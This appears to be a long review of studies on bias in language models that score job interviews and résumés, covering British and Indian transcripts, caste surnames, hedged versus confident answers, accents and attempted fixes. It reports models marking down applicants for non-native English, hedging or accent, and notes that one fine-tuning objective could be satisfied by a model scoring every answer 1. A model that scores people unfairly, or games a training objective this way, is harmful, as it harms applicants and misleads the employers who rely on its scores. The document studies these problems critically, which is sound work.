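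The Indian participants were all students at the researchers' university and reported professional fluency in English. The researchers recruited the other group through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and accepted only people whose first language was English. This group consisted of 93 British, four Irish and three American participants. All participants were looking for work. Technical problems with some recordings left 99 Indian and 95 British interviews to analyse.

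The table shows the median scores from GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also shows how likely a random Indian transcript is to outscore a random British one, counting ties as half.

| Measure | Indian median (GPT-4o) | British median (GPT-4o) | Chance that the Indian transcript scores higher (GPT-4o) | Same chance (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 2.75 | 3.25 | 24% | 20% |
| Positive impression | 2.50 | 3.33 | 23% | 20% |
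| Self-promotion | 2.50 | 2.75 | 39% | 47% |
| Storytelling | 2.00 | 3.00 | 21% | 25% |

The chances follow from the Mann–Whitney U test, which Rao and colleagues used to compare the groups. The test sets every Indian transcript against every British one, which makes 99 × 95 = 9,405 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the Indian transcript scored higher, plus half the number of ties. For hireability with GPT-4o, U was 2,284.5, so the chance is

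$$\frac{U}{n_{\text{India}}\; n_{\text{UK}}} = \frac{2284.5}{99 \times 95} \approx 0.24$$

If the two groups had scored equally well, it would be about 50%.

A gap this large would keep many Indian applicants off a shortlist. If scores follow a bell curve in each group, a 24% chance means the averages are about one standard deviation apart. An employer whose cutoff let through half of the British applicants would then let through only about 16% of the Indian ones.

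### Storytelling and self-promotion

With both models, the gap between the British and Indian transcripts was smallest in self-promotion, where it should be largest if the models were mainly penalising modesty. Neither model's scores differed significantly on the statement about talking proudly of one's experience or education, and Gemini scored the Indian transcripts very slightly higher on it. Among the self-promotion statements, GPT-4o's largest gap was on letting others know that one is valuable to the organisation, where the Indian transcript would score higher than the British one 35% of the time.

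Gemini's scores showed no significant gap in overall self-promotion, although the margin of error on its 47% is about eight percentage points, so there could still be a modest gap. Gemini also produced the largest gap in hireability. Too little self-promotion by the Indian applicants can hardly explain that gap, because Gemini scored them about the same as the British applicants on self-promotion.

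Storytelling has the largest gap with GPT-4o, but not with Gemini. Because the score rests on a single statement, that the interviewee "provided a clear and concise story", the median for an odd number of transcripts is always a whole number. The medians of 2 and 3 are therefore as close as two different medians could be. The 21% in the table is more informative and confirms that the gap is large.

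A low storytelling score may be accurate. The young Indian students may have answered with general accounts of what they usually do, as the Swiss applicants in the study by Bangerter and colleagues mostly did. Or they may have told stories with a long background and a late result, which the model didn't rate as clear or concise. A single score can't show whether the applicants differed in what they said or in how they said it. Some of the questions, such as those on career goals, didn't call for a story, but this should have affected both groups about equally because the researchers drew the questions at random.

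An employer who counts a storytelling score towards an applicant's result is applying a cultural preference, even if the score is accurate. The prompt treats both stories and self-promotion as merits without specifying a job, so the model's scores can't reflect whether the job needs either.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may contain their own biases, and they suggest that future studies write prompts with recruiters or vary the wording. To keep their own opinions out, they took detailed statements from published research, but the hireability statements come from a 2009 study of recommendation letters for academic jobs. They describe three of these statements but report results for four, and a median of 2.75 is possible only with four. The prompt therefore probably contained twelve statements rather than eleven.

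The hireability gap is harder to attribute to the prompt. Its hireability statements cover whether the model would hire the person and whether they would be an effective employee, which are reasonable criteria for any applicant. But the same prompt also included statements about self-promotion and stories, which may have influenced the hireability scores. Scoring the transcripts again with only the hireability statements would be a simple way to test this.

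### What the language features explain

Rao and colleagues also checked whether measurable features of the applicants' language could account for the gap. They calculated five for each transcript:

- the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the average length of a sentence
- the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is higher for text with short words and short sentences
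- the share of hedging words such as "maybe"
- the share of assertive words such as "clearly"

They then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much the score changes with one feature, or with the country, while the others stay the same. The table shows the British advantage that remained after accounting for these features. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

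| Measure | British advantage (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Positive impression | 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Self-promotion | 0.28 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Storytelling | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.04 |

The paper doesn't specify whether these are GPT-4o's scores or Gemini's. For three of the four measures, the remaining advantage is close to the difference between GPT-4o's medians, which suggests the five features explain little of the gap.

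The remainder includes the effects of everything that differs between the groups and isn't among the five features, including work experience, whether people gave a result, how well the software transcribed them, and age. The researchers see it as a sign of "culturally conditioned preferences" in the models, but they left participants' age and sex out of the regression, although they knew both.

They also conclude that the models penalised long sentences, which could harm speakers of formal Indian academic English. Their numbers don't support this. Sentence length appears twice in the regression, once by itself and once inside the reading-ease formula, so the two features have a correlation of −0.93. If *L* is the number of words per sentence and *S* the number of syllables per word, their combined effect on hireability is

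$$-0.014\,L - 0.016\,(206.8 - 1.015\,L - 84.6\,S) \approx \text{constant} + 0.002\,L + 1.35\,S$$

The two effects of sentence length almost cancel. Making every sentence ten words longer would raise the score by about 0.02 points, while adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word would raise it by 0.14. The other three measures show the same pattern. The models seem to have given higher scores to transcripts with longer words, while sentence length seems to have made little difference. Speech has no full stops, so the length of a transcribed sentence depends partly on where the transcription software put the full stops.

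Rao and colleagues acknowledge that sentence length and reading ease are correlated, but kept both features because each improved the fit. The correlation makes the separate estimates for the two features hard to interpret, but it doesn't distort the estimate of the British advantage.

Transcripts with a lower type-token ratio, meaning less varied vocabulary, scored higher for storytelling and self-promotion. The researchers suggest that the models preferred coherence to a wide vocabulary. But the ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because speakers repeat common words, so the models may have given higher scores to people who said more. The regression doesn't include transcript length, so if the British participants talked for longer, that could explain some of their advantage.

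Transcripts with more hedges scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant and could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence that hedging is harmless, because people who hedge may differ from others in many ways. An experiment that changes only the hedges in an answer is a better test.

### Names that signal caste, region and sex

The transcripts in the main comparison contained no names, so names can't have affected those scores. To test whether names would matter, Rao and colleagues made eight versions of each of 50 Indian transcripts. The versions differed only in the name, which suggested a man or a woman, a North or a South Indian, and an upper or a lower caste. GPT-4o scored all 400 versions.

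Neither caste nor region had a significant effect on any of the four measures. Sex had a small effect on hireability and positive impression, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.034, but the effect disappeared in a follow-up comparison. Three characteristics and four measures made twelve tests, so two such results would not be very surprising even if names had no effect.

This properly matched test makes it less likely that GPT-4o scores an interview lower because of a lower-caste surname. But every version had an Indian name, so the test can't show how GPT-4o would score the same transcript under a British name such as Emily Clarke.

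A résumé-selection task produced a very different result. In *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models*, Zaveri and Shah (2025) gave OpenAI's models twelve engineering résumés at a time and asked for the best three, with little information about the job. They had randomly assigned the résumés surnames from three groups, with four from Scheduled Castes (once called untouchable), four from Scheduled Tribes (India's indigenous peoples), and four from everyone else. Over 1,000 rounds, the last group would have received about a third of the places by chance, but GPT-3.5 gave it 84% and GPT-4 gave it 64%. These shares fell to 43% and 37% when the researchers first showed the models three résumés of people already hired, one from each group.

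GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, which may explain part of the contrast, but the task probably matters too. A model can give two similar applicants the same score when it scores one interview at a time. When it has to choose three of twelve applicants and the instructions are vague, a slight preference for a surname can determine who is chosen. An employer who scores applicants one by one and then asks the model to break ties could make surnames matter again.

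Newer models appear to show less caste bias on average. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent models with public weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They put 80 names on each résumé and had the models score it from 0 to 100. Surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes had no statistically significant effect on the scores.

Some individual differences were still large. GPT-OSS-120B gave one IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and only the first surname is on the researchers' list for the disadvantaged groups. On a legal résumé, a different model favoured the disadvantaged group by the same margin, with 78 for Sneha Yadav and 55 for Sneha Jha. Searching thousands of scores for the most extreme pairs will turn up some like these, so they are not evidence of caste bias. They do show that an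 irrelevant detail can change a score substantially, which is bad for the applicant who gets 55 even if the groups score equally overall.

Roy and colleagues also compared South Asian first names with names typical of white, black, Hispanic and other Asian Americans. Three of the four models showed no significant differences. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, did. In one case, it gave a surgeon's résumé a median score of 85 with South Asian women's names and 78 with Hispanic men's. None of this suggests that a model would mark down the Indian interviews merely because it recognised the speakers as Indian, but a résumé shows much less of how a person speaks than a transcript does.

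### Students against older job seekers

The two groups differed in much more than their country, as the original samples of 100 each show.

| | Indian group | British group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | All 18 to 23 | Half 30 or older |
| Students | 100 | 64 |
| Women | 42 | 64 |
| English | Professional fluency, by own report | First language |
| Recruited through | University | Prolific |

The most obvious problem is that the British group may have had more professional experience, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge but didn't measure. A 35-year-old who has managed a shop has a better answer to a question about leadership than a 19-year-old who once organised a college festival, and has probably had more practice at being interviewed. Most of the British participants were also students, but at least 14 of those 64 students were 30 or older, since only 50 British participants were under 30.

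In reply, the researchers note that everyone in both groups was looking for work and preparing for interviews at their own pace. Preparation can teach people to structure an answer, but the younger participants would still have ten fewer years of experience to draw examples from. The researchers accept that the age difference could have affected the results and recommend that future studies match participants more closely.

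Age is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the British participants under 30 scored no better than the Indian students, those aged 30 or older would have to score almost 0.9 points higher than the younger ones to produce the overall British advantage of 0.44 points in hireability. The overlap between the two countries' scores suggests a standard deviation of around half a point within each group, so the older participants would have to be nearly two standard deviations ahead. Experience would rarely make that much difference in answers to general questions, but it could plausibly account for a third or half of the gap.

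The researchers could narrow this down without recording new interviews by comparing the Indian students with only the youngest British interviewees. There might be only a few dozen of them, but that should be enough to show a gap of one standard deviation.

The way participants were recruited is a less obvious problem. Three of the four researchers work at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore, which is presumably where the Indian students came from. People at a specialised technical institute may talk about their work differently from other Indians, for example by describing a software project in detail and saying little about the people involved. The British participants had signed up to a website for paid studies, so many had probably explained themselves to researchers before. Comparing these two groups therefore provides little evidence of how Indians in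 general would fare against Britons.

### First language and transcription errors

All the British participants spoke English as their first language, but it was probably a second language for most of the Indian participants, even if they spoke it well. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect grammar, word choice and hesitation rather than differences in how people from the two countries present themselves. Employers may have good reason to want clear English, but it is a separate requirement from confidence or a good story, and some jobs need it much less than others.

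Speech-recognition software can make this difference look larger than it is. *Svarah* (Javed, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) tested several programs on recordings of 117 English speakers from across India and measured the word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per hundred words spoken. The base version of Whisper had an error rate of 13.6% for the Indian speakers and 2.9% for native speakers in a separate set of recordings. The large version's rates were 7.2% and 1.6%.

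In a 500-word interview, an error rate of 13.6% means 68 errors, and 2.9% means about 15. A language model may well rate an applicant as hard to follow if the transcript has 68 errors. Error rates also vary within India. With the large version, Javed and colleagues found an error rate of 4.5% for native speakers of Maithili and 11.6% for native speakers of Bodo, a language of the north-east.

These rates probably overstate the problem in Rao and colleagues' study. The native speakers were reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than spontaneous speech, although the large version still made errors in 6.2% of words when the Indians read aloud. The software may also transcribe students at an English-speaking university more accurately than the wider range of people in *Svarah*. Rao and colleagues describe their software as the base model of the Whisper service. If that means the base version,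 the higher rates are more relevant.

The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names of people, places and organisations, which they had replaced with placeholders. This is reassuring, but they don't report how many errors remained in each country's transcripts, and they acknowledge that subtle errors may have affected the language features, particularly for the Indian group. A misheard verb in the sentence that gives a story's result could affect the results more than a misspelt city. Correcting all 194 transcripts by hand and scoring them again would show whether transcription errors affected the findings.

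### Would recruiters have given the same scores?

Rao and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores, so they acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect real differences in how well the applicants performed. They still find the British group's higher scores concerning, because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers". They recommend that recruiters from different cultures rate such interviews in future.

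This reply is weak because random selection makes two groups comparable only if they come from the same population. A random sample of students at one Indian university and a random sample of British Prolific users would still differ in age, experience and first language.

*Towards Smarter Hiring* provides part of the missing baseline. In that study, Maity, Deroy and Sarkar (2025) collected 3,890 transcripts of practice interview answers from people in Asia who spoke English as a second language. Three professional HR managers and several language models scored every transcript from 0 to 5. The answers averaged about 70 words, and the questions covered topics like hobbies and strengths rather than asking for a story. The table compares the managers' average scores with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o.

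| Criterion | HR managers | GPT-4 Turbo | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.16 | 2.44 | 0.21 |
| Coherence | 2.31 | 1.98 | 0.19 |
| Tone and politeness | 3.35 | 3.38 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 2.52 | 2.79 | 0.23 |
| Conciseness | 2.36 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Grammar | 2.35 | 2.17 | 0.22 |

GPT-4 Turbo and the managers both gave these speakers an average of 2.5 across the six criteria, so the model was not harsher overall. It was harsher by a third of a point on coherence, the criterion closest to storytelling. Because there was no group of native speakers, nobody can tell whether it would have been just as strict with them.

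Kendall's tau measures how closely the model's ranking of applicants matches the managers' ranking. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means they agree on which of two applicants is better 60% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Similar average scores can therefore hide a great deal of disagreement about individual applicants. The managers also agreed only moderately with one another. Maity and colleagues recommend that a person check the scores.

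### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison between Britain and India using current models. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* by Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026) provides some related evidence because it includes newer models and a human baseline, but it studies emails in Japanese, not job interviews.

The researchers paired emails by learners of Japanese, such as requests for a recommendation letter, with versions that native speakers had rewritten to say the same thing. Each of 1,536 Japanese people read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5 on nine statements, without knowing who the writer was. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same emails.

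People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 points lower for status (intelligence, competence and education) and 0.49 points lower for solidarity (warmth and trustworthiness). All six models also rated the learners lower on all three. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.95 points for fluency and 0.62 for status, so it marked learners down on competence for imperfect Japanese about as much as people did. Every model had a smaller gap than people for solidarity.

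If English interviews work the same way, non-native language could account for much of the Indian applicants' lower scores, and newer models might not remove this effect. Human recruiters might also have produced much the same gap. In that case the model would be repeating a common human judgement, though the scores would still be unfair, since the learners' emails had the same content as the native speakers'. But the Japanese raters treated learners from different countries about equally, while all six models gave significantly different ratings to learners with different first languages. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models were reacting to finer details of the text. An employer who switched from people to a model might therefore create new gaps between groups of foreign applicants.

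However, models don't favour Western languages in every task. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) had language models grade identical content in several languages on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest grades, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The differences, about 0.4 to 0.5 points, were as large as the British advantage in hireability, but in the opposite direction. If the result carried over to interviews, an Indian applicant who lost points for speaking English might gain some by answering in Hindi.

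## Hedged and confident answers with the same content

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested hedging by pairing each of 100 interview questions for software engineers with two matched answers, one hedged and one confident.

In each simulated interview, a language model scored the answers to ten random questions from 1 to 5. It then read all ten answers in one style, along with its own scores and reasons, and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. The researchers ran 20 interviews per style with each of seven models.

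Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, so the hedged average was about 20% lower. The figure in the abstract is 25.6% lower, but that is the 0.666-point gap as a share of the hedged average.

All seven models scored the confident answers higher on average. The gap ranged from 0.39 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.30 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These gaps could easily decide who advances under the cutoff of 3 that the researchers used in their software. Every model's average for hedged answers was below 3, and six of the seven averages for confident answers were above it. Confident candidates also did better in the final decisions, but those results are not separate evidence, because the models based the decisions on scores they had already given.

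### How equal the answers were

Here are three of the pairs, shortened.

| Question | Hedged answer | Confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is your greatest strength as a software engineer? | "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving"; enjoys breaking down complex issues | "My greatest strength is problem-solving"; breaks problems into parts and applies efficient algorithms |
| How do you balance multiple projects? | "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact" and keeps track of deadlines | Uses task management tools, sets clear priorities and allocates time efficiently |
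| Explain Big-O notation. | A way to analyse the efficiency of algorithms, "mainly" their worst-case use of time and memory | A description of an algorithm's worst-case use of time and memory |

The paired answers are similar in content but not identical. Only the confident speaker mentions task management tools, and only the hedging speaker mentions urgency. The hedging speaker responds to a question about their greatest strength with "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer it. In the third pair, "mainly" makes the hedged answer more accurate, since programmers also use Big-O notation for average and best cases. These differences in content may have widened or narrowed the 0.666-point difference in scores.

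Kharchenko and colleagues also analysed the reasons that six of the models gave for their final decisions. The most common complaint was a lack of detail, which came up in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. The researchers infer from this similarity that both versions were about equally detailed. The complaint was fair in both cases, because the published answers are only a sentence or two long.

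Other comments differed more. Llama 3.3 70B praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of the 11 confident interviews but none of the 11 hedged ones. It credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 confident interviews and 2 hedged ones. Cohere's Command R+ praised clarity in all 11 confident interviews and 8 hedged ones.

A model's stated reason for a score may not be what caused it, and some of the researchers' examples are weak. For example, they cite a score of 2 that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave to an explanation of microservices (a way of building software from small separate parts) as a case of bias against hedging, but the part of the answer they quote contains no hedge.

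The scoring criteria could also explain part of the penalty. They define a 2 as showing a skill "inconsistently", and a 3 or more as showing it consistently. Someone who says "I try to prioritize" admits they may not always manage it, so a model that applied the criteria literally might give a lower score. Rescoring the same answers with those words removed from the criteria would show how much they affect the penalty.

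### Three attempts to remove the penalty

Kharchenko and colleagues first added an instruction not to let hedging affect the score. They then also asked the model to explain its thinking and gave it three pairs of answers to treat as equal. Finally, they fine-tuned (further trained) five of the models to treat hedged and confident answers alike. The table shows the gap in points after each attempt.

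| Model | No change | Instruction | Instruction, reasoning and examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.96 | – |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
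| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The instruction alone reduced the average gap by 11%, and adding reasoning and examples brought the reduction to 23%. The results varied widely between models. Reasoning and examples removed most of the gap for OLMoE but widened it for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, also found that the effect of an assertive style depends on the prompting method. With an ordinary prompt, making one answer sound more assertive shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. One step-by-step method increased the shift to between 8 and 14 points, while another kept it to 2 points or less. An employer therefore can't assume that asking a model to reason carefully will make it ignore style.

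Fine-tuning appears to work best, but the 66% reduction that Kharchenko and colleagues report compares the average gap for seven models before fine-tuning with the average for only five after it. The two models they couldn't fine-tune included Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest gap. For the five they did fine-tune, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.23, a reduction of 59%.

There is a more serious problem with what the training rewards. It adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

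$$L = 0.5\,(s_h - s_c)^2 + 0.5\,D + 0.2\,H + 0.01\,(s_h^2 + s_c^2)$$

Here $s_h$ and $s_c$ are the scores for the hedged and confident answers, *D* is the difference between the two answers in the probabilities the model gives to each possible score, and *H* is the difference between its internal representations of them. The first three terms are zero if the model treats both answers alike, and the last is smallest when both scores are low. A model could therefore minimize all four terms by giving every answer a 1.

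The training doesn't reward accurate scores, and the researchers report no test of whether the fine-tuned models could still tell good answers from bad ones. The gap could therefore have shrunk partly because the models became worse at grading.

### A large penalty and a small group gap

Kharchenko and colleagues treat hedging mainly as a marker of gender. They cite Olof Arnell's thesis on job interviews, in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. Under the style-gap formula, the effect on women's average score is this difference multiplied by the penalty.

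The published hedged answers contain roughly one hedge in 20 words, or 50 per 1,000. If the penalty is proportional to how densely someone hedges, then

$$G = \frac{0.666}{50} \times (22.1 - 20.32) \approx 0.024$$

This gap is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 and half of the men pass, about 49% of the women do.

The gap would be larger if each hedge lowered the score by the full 0.666 points even in a longer answer. In answers of 100 words, women would lose 0.12 points more than men, and about 44% would pass. But the average man would also lose nearly 1.4 points for his two hedges, which is hard to believe on a five-point scale.

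The estimate also depends on which kinds of hedge a model penalises. In Arnell's interviews, women used 10.95 hedging verbs per 1,000 words and men used 6.96, while men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs such as "might". If a model penalised "I think" but not "might", the first estimate would roughly double, to about 0.05 points.

Other research also suggests that the gender difference is small. Leaper and Robnett (2011), in *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, combined 29 studies and found a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen woman will be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, a student thesis from Stockholm University, examined 40 job interviews and found no significant difference between men and women on most of the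 features it covered, which included hedges.

An applicant who hedges in every sentence could still lose the full 0.67 points, whatever the average for their group.

### Hedging by culture and first language

Penalising hedging would seriously disadvantage a whole culture only if its members hedged much more than other applicants. The evidence on this is thin and mixed. *Hedging in spoken conversations by Norwegian learners of English* reports that advanced learners hedged less as a group than native speakers, although some individuals hedged in much the same way as native speakers. On that evidence, a model that penalised hedging would favour Norwegians over native speakers. In academic speech, people who use English as a shared second language can hedge more than native speakers. People may also hedge differently in interviews than in conversation or at conferences.

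Differences in hedging are unlikely to explain the gap between British and Indian applicants in the study by Rao and colleagues. GPT-4o's median hireability scores for the two groups were half a point apart. If the penalty depends on how densely people hedge, the Indian applicants would have needed about 38 more hedges per 1,000 words than the British applicants to produce that gap. That difference is nearly twice the total rate of hedging in Arnell's interviews.

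Hedging also did not significantly predict scores in those transcripts. Rao and colleagues give no unit for their hedging measure, but the margin of error makes sense only if the measure is a percentage of words. In that case, one more hedge per 100 words went with a hireability score 0.13 points higher (plausible range: 0.07 lower to 0.33 higher). The matched test implies a score 0.13 points lower, which is outside that range.

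Several explanations could reconcile the two results. Fluent speakers may hedge more, because phrases such as "sort of" are idiomatic, and their fluency could hide a penalty for hedging. A hedge may also matter less in a full interview, where the model has much more to judge. Or GPT-4o may be less sensitive to hedging than the models in the matched test. Researchers could test these explanations by adding hedges to the real transcripts, or removing them, and scoring each version again.

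One test by Kharchenko and colleagues relates more to first language than to gender. They removed words such as "a" and "the" from answers, as some Korean and Eastern European learners of English do, and called the result accented text. Four of the seven models gave these answers significantly different scores. The researchers report only p-values, so readers can't tell whether the difference was large enough to affect anyone's chances. Missing articles are also a matter of grammar rather than self-presentation, so the result doesn't show how the models treat modesty.

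### Whether hedging is a fair sign of uncertainty

A hedge may indicate something about ability in a real interview, but not in a matched test, where the same knowledge is supposed to lie behind both answers. Kharchenko and colleagues told the models to treat "I know how to use Python and SQL" and "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL" as equal, though an employer could reasonably expect more from the first speaker. They also told the models to equate always taking the initiative with trying to take it, which are different claims.

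People seem to hedge more on unfamiliar subjects. *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, from UC Davis, describes an experiment in which students wrote emails on various topics. Men were tentative about make-up and women about changing a tyre, especially when they thought they were writing to someone of the opposite sex. So the same person, with the same knowledge, may hedge more with one listener than with another. An applicant who hedges out of deference to an interviewer may be sure of the facts.

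Some hedges also make an answer more accurate. When the clinic worker says "I think it helped", she allows that something else may have reduced the double bookings. "Perhaps two" shows that the number is approximate. A scorer that penalises these phrases encourages applicants to sound more certain than they are, which is a bad habit in an auditor or a nurse. It would be fairer to score answers to technical questions on whether they are right. An interviewer who asks about past behaviour can follow up by asking what the applicant is unsure of.

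People can ignore hedging when they can check the answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with factual questions, giving human and model judges a reference answer to compare with each response. Human judges were right 87.3% of the time when the response was neutral and 87.0% when it expressed uncertainty. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct responses when they were neutral, but only 73.7% when they contained phrases such as "I'm not sure". It also accepted slightly fewer of them when they contained phrases such as "I am confident" than when they were neutral.

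The human result may not carry over to interviews, which rarely have a reference answer. In the experiment by Schmid Mast and colleagues, the Canadian recruiters strongly preferred a confident actor to one who said "I'm not sure", though the two also differed in other ways. Kharchenko and colleagues did not compare the models with human raters, so recruiters might have penalised the hedged answers just as much as the models did.

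### Newer and larger models

Kharchenko and colleagues acknowledge that most leading commercial models are larger than the models in their study. Size made no clear difference among those they tested. Command R+, the largest, had a gap close to the average, while the second largest, Llama 3.3 70B, had the widest.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found a clearer benefit from size. When correct responses were worded uncertainly, the share that Llama 3 8B accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, while the share that the 70B version accepted fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more correct responses when they were hedged. The newer GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell much more than Llama 3 70B's, so newer models are not always less sensitive to hedging.

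Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, had some later models judge pairs of responses in which one was better. They made the worse response more assertive and the better one less assertive, then counted how often a judge that had originally chosen correctly changed its verdict.

| Judge | Correct verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
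| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Prometheus-7B, fine-tuned for judging | 68.4% |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Across the twelve kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times, but also from wrong to right 291 times. The result for Prometheus should concern employers who buy a small model fine-tuned for grading, because such a model may be much more easily swayed by tone than a good general model.

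Even these later models are well behind those of late 2026. *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026) still lists a penalty for uncertainty among the known biases of model judges, but cites earlier work for it. Nobody appears to have tested the latest models on hedged and confident interview answers. These models will probably penalize hedging less than the ones Kharchenko and colleagues tested, especially when answers are long and the criteria require specific facts. But interview answers are harder to check than factual ones, so tone may have more effect on the score.

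## Same qualifications, different accent, name or cultural marker

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Washington reported a test that, unlike the hedging test, kept the wording the same and changed the accent. They gave four audio models identical scripts in five accents and had the models rate both delivery and content. They also ran a check with 52 human speakers.

The models called some speech unclear even though they had transcribed it correctly. A person who calls an applicant unclear may have missed some words or may just find the accent unfamiliar. A correct transcript shows that the model recognized the words, so the accent was probably the reason for the label. Employers can check for this by asking for a transcript whenever a model gives an applicant a low mark for clarity.

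Scoring delivery and content separately also helps locate a bias. An accent might fairly affect the delivery score in a few jobs, such as telephone work with customers who struggle to follow it, but identical words should get identical content scores in any job.

When a scorer reads transcripts, like the one Rao and colleagues built, the risk is that an accent causes transcription errors. Major speech-to-text systems also make far more of these errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, according to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025). Audio models don't need a separate transcript, but because they process the sound directly, they keep cues such as accent and perceived gender (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, *The Voice Behind the Words*, 2026). An employer that switches from transcripts to audio may therefore avoid some errors but introduce a new source of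 bias.

Human interviewers react to accents too. SPSP, a society for social psychologists, describes studies of equally qualified candidates with different accents. In most of them, the candidate with the standard accent (an American accent in the United States, for example) was more likely to get the job. An audio model that marks down foreign accents may therefore be no worse in this respect than a human interviewer.

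### Voices that don't sound as intended

The check with human speakers is useful because computer-generated accents can be unconvincing. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), online workers listened to ready-made voices from two companies and said which accent they heard. For Speechify's voices, their answers matched the company's label 98% of the time for American and 67% for Indian. For ElevenLabs' voices, the match was 100% for American, but only 12% for Indian and 10% for African. A researcher testing for bias against Indian accents with such a voice might find none because the voice didn't sound Indian.

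A model can also report an accent that isn't there. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, generated short professional remarks in standard American English and paired each recording with pictures of Korean, white and black people, all wearing the same grey polo shirt. Most of the commercial models described the speech as non-native when the face was Asian, although the sound was the same. Human listeners also make this mistake, which researchers call reverse linguistic stereotyping.

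When the recordings were in Korean, however, the same models rated speakers as more competent whichever face accompanied the recording, with the largest gains for white and black faces. Kim and colleagues suggest that fluent Korean from someone who looks foreign exceeds expectations. So the same face can lower an applicant's score in one language and raise it in another. An employer can avoid both effects by not sending the model a picture.

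### Why accent mattered least in candidate reviews

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that accents made little difference when models assessed job candidates. It tested 12 audio models on five tasks. In the candidate review, the model acted as a senior HR manager and judged the speaker's competence, manner, cultural fit and suitable pay. The other tasks were to suggest hobbies for the speaker, cast them in a film, assess them as a customer in a luxury shop, and make up a short story for them.

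The main accent test used recordings of 406 people who spoke English as a second language and had all read the same paragraph aloud. Their first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Another language model picked out the attributes in each response, such as a hobby or a level of pay, so that Lin and colleagues could compare how often each one came up for each accent. Their measure for an attribute is

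$$\text{nTVD} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/n} \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g}\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \left|P_g(v) - \bar{P}(v)\right|\right)$$

where *n* is the number of accents, $P_g(v)$ is the share of responses to accent *g* that contain the value *v*, and $\bar{P}(v)$ is the average of those shares across accents. Suppose a model calls 70% of the Korean speakers competent and the average across accents is 60%. The bracket is then 0.1, which means that one Korean speaker in ten would need a different verdict to match the average. The result is 0 if the model treats all accents alike and 100 if its responses to them have nothing in common.

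The table shows the average across the 12 models. The second accent test used 24 speakers who each read the same 400 sentences, and the gender test used recordings of 91 actors.

| Task | Accent, 406 speakers | Accent, 24 speakers | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hobbies | 12.3 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| Sizing up a shopper | 11.7 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Making up a story | 9.9 | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Casting a film | 8.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
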